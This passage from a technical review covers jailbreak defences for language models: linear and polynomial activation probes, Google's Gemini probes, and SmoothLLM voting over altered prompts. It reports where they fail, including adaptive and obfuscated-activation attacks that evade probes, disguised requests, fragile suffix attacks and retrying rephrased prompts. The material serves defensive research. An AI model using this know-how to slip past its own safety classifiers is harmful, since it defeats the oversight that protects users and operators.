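A sigmoid turns the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, z has 5,376 entries, so the probe has 5,377 weights. Running the probe adds almost no computation because the language model already computes the activations, whereas screening every prompt with a second language model can double the computation.

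The probe is linear in the activations but not in the text, because many nonlinear layers come between them. The linear argument of 2014 therefore applies only in part. Many small changes to the activations could still add up to a large change in the score, but an attacker has to find words that produce those changes.

### Truncated polynomial classifiers

A linear probe can't detect some combinations of features. Suppose two activations are each either 1 or −1, and a prompt is harmful when they have the same sign. No weighted sum separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, but the product of the two activations does.

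Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such products to a linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2026. A full set of weights for every pair of activations in Gemma would have about 29 million entries, and higher degrees would need far more. They therefore use 64 learned directions u for each degree k:

$$s_n=w_0+w^\top z+\sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,\big(u_{k,r}^\top z\big)^k.$$

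They train the linear part first, freeze it, train the second-degree part on top, and repeat this up to the fifth degree. Anyone can then cut the sum short at any degree n and still have a working classifier. With n = 1, the classifier is the original linear probe.

The classifier can also stop before evaluating every degree. After each one, it converts the score to a probability and stops if the result is close enough to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, it stops if the linear part gives a prompt a 97% probability of being harmful, but goes on to the second degree if the probability is 70%. Stopping early often gave about the same accuracy as the full polynomial, and on average used only slightly more compute than the linear probe.

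The table gives F1 scores on about 1,700 test prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and a perfect score is 100. The neural networks have about as many weights as the polynomials.

| Language model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
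| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. All of these probes had scored between 95 and 99 on held-out prompts from the training collection, so moving to the test prompts changed scores about ten times as much as the choice of probe did. The polynomial probe's gain was larger on one unfamiliar dataset, ToxicChat, where F1 rose from 46 to 58 and the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged fell from 12.5% to 8.0%.

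Oldfield and colleagues report no adaptive attack. The many adversarial prompts in their test set come from a fixed collection published in 2024 and were not designed to evade these probes. An adaptive test would need to examine early stopping in particular, because the higher degrees never run when the linear part is confident that a prompt is harmless. On such prompts, the classifier is no more robust than a linear probe.

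### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds, including prompts of up to about a million tokens. Their work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model.

Averaging over tokens works badly on such long inputs, because a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of a million contributes a ten-thousandth of the average. The nonlinear probes first pass each token's activations through a small ReLU network, then combine the tokens in different ways. An attention probe gives each token a learned weight. MultiMax adds up the highest token scores from several scoring rules. A rolling attention probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the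 highest. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, produced a more complicated variant of MultiMax.

The table gives error rates, with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison. The first column shows the share of long, ordinary prompts wrongly flagged as harmful, and the other columns show the share of harmful prompts missed. Another Gemini model disguised the requests in the last column.

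| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, several turns | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
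| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The ordinary attention probe is nonlinear, but it still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. Replacing the linear probe's average with the highest moving average cut the share of attacks it missed from 99% to 2%. However, the modified probe also raised false alarms on 75% of harmless conversations about security, so it would be hard to use. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as redesigning it, but made training 22 times as expensive.

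The comparison doesn't show how much nonlinearity contributed, because the nonlinear probes also combine the tokens differently. The linear probes may also have been poorly trained. On a separate set of classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe typically ranked a positive example above a negative one 81% of the time. Linear probes from earlier work reached 94% on the same tasks, and the attention probe reached about 98%. Kramár and colleagues blame their linear probe's lower score on training settings they had chosen for larger probes.

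The four probes with the lowest overall error were all nonlinear, but they missed between 23.0% and 42.5% of the disguised requests. The lowest figure is for a variant of rolling attention that is not in the table. These attacks were not strictly adaptive, because the model that disguised the requests got no feedback from the probes. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, presented at ICLR in 2026, found that an attacker with full access to the model could evade probes, though some designs held up better than others.

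A probe can also decide which prompts need a closer look. When Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of prompts on which their probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower overall error than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic, in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second probe combined with a separate language-model classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model. These results are for the whole system, so they show that a strong safeguard can include linear probes, but not how well the probes work alone.

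### Voting over altered prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing to prompts. Their defence works as follows.

1. Make N copies of the prompt, and in each one replace a random q% of the characters with random characters. (Other versions insert characters or replace a continuous stretch.)
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Use a separate judge to decide whether each response complies with a harmful request.
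4. Take a majority vote, and return a random response from the winning side.

They designed it for attacks that append a computer-generated string, or suffix, to a harmful request. These suffixes are fragile, and changing a tenth of their characters often makes them fail. The guarantee assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once k or more of the suffix's characters have changed. If α is the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack, the vote succeeds with probability

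$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Changing 10% of a 168-character prompt alters 16 characters, and about nine of them fall in the adversarial suffix if it is 95 characters long. If five changes to the suffix are enough to break the attack, the chance α that one altered copy stops it is about 99%. Even if α is 80%, a vote over ten copies stops the attack 99.4% of the time. But if α is below one half, a vote over many copies favours the attacker, as it does for images.

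SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only attacks already known to be fragile. This makes it much weaker than Cohen and colleagues' certificate for images, which covers every change within a radius, however the attacker found it.

In the first tests, suffix attacks succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open language models. With more than six copies of the prompt and enough characters replaced, both rates fell below 1%. Against an attack that rewords the request in ordinary language, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but reduced it far more on GPT-3.5. The defence also made the models less useful. Changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

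Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. They built a smooth substitute for the defence, attacked the substitute, and used the resulting prompts against the real defence. These prompts worked no better than ordinary attack prompts. The defence may be robust, or the substitute may have been poor, as the imitation networks used against random image transformations had been.

### What later tests found

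Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption and found that it rarely holds. On Llama 2, the success rate of suffix attacks after k random replacements was roughly

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

which is 4.4% for six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, they calculate that ten copies are typically enough to stop an attack 95% of the time.

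This is more realistic, but the calculation applies ε to each suffix, whereas the measured rate is an average over many suffixes. If one suffix in twenty survived every change and the rest always failed, the average would also be 5%, and voting would never stop the one that survives. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the altered copies, and they tested only models with about seven billion parameters.

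Wider comparisons have been less favourable to SmoothLLM. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) found that attacks succeeded against it 30.3% of the time, the highest rate among the defences compared, and that it wrongly blocked harmless prompts relatively often. The paper suggests that changing characters works mainly against suffix attacks. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026), nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B defended by SmoothLLM succeeded between 0% and 60% of the time, with an average of 20%.

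The 2026 evaluation also included harmful and harmless requests. With SmoothLLM, the model answered 8% of the harmful requests, compared with 2.5% without a defence, perhaps because the random changes hid words that would have triggered a refusal. It refused 10% of the harmless requests with SmoothLLM and 8% without it. Erase-and-Check, a stricter related defence that deletes parts of the prompt and screens what remains, let no harmful requests through but refused 46.8% of the harmless ones.

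Other designers have added randomness in different places. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) changes the prompt in ways that preserve its meaning, because random character changes protect only moderately against reworded requests and impair ordinary answers. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. It also notes that many smoothing defences rely on a second language model, which may itself need defending.

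### How far the image results carry over

The image attacks described earlier rely on small, continuous changes to pixels, but text is made of discrete tokens. An attacker can still compute gradients with respect to the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model, though following a gradient rarely produces a vector that matches a real token. A failed gradient attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images.

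Text also has no obvious perturbation budget, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting every word can preserve it. Robey and colleagues therefore set no limit on the attacker, who may use any prompt that gets a harmful response. Without a limit, robust accuracy at 8/255 has no direct equivalent, and a success rate describes only the attacks that someone tried. The number k in SmoothLLM's guarantee counts the changes that the defence must make, so it isn't a budget for the attacker.

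Text is closer than images to the spam experiments of 2008 in one respect, because an attacker can lose something by disguising a request. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions disguised in two ways that had evaded an older safeguard. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. The theorem that favours random mixtures over any single classifier assumes that the attacker is penalised for changing the input, so it may suit text better than images, though SmoothLLM's designers did not base their defence on it.

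Retrying matters at least as much for attacks on language models as for attacks on image classifiers. SmoothLLM makes new random changes to the prompt for every request, so a prompt that works only occasionally can still succeed if the attacker keeps submitting it. A deterministic probe gives the same prompt the same score every time, but the attacker can rephrase the prompt and try again.

In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, testers sent 695,000 queries to an older safeguard and found 13 serious weaknesses, or about one for every 53,000. A newer classifier, which examines each response together with its prompt, had two in 226,000 queries. That is less than half the older rate, but the counts are small, and at the older rate testers would find two or fewer in 226,000 queries about one time in five.
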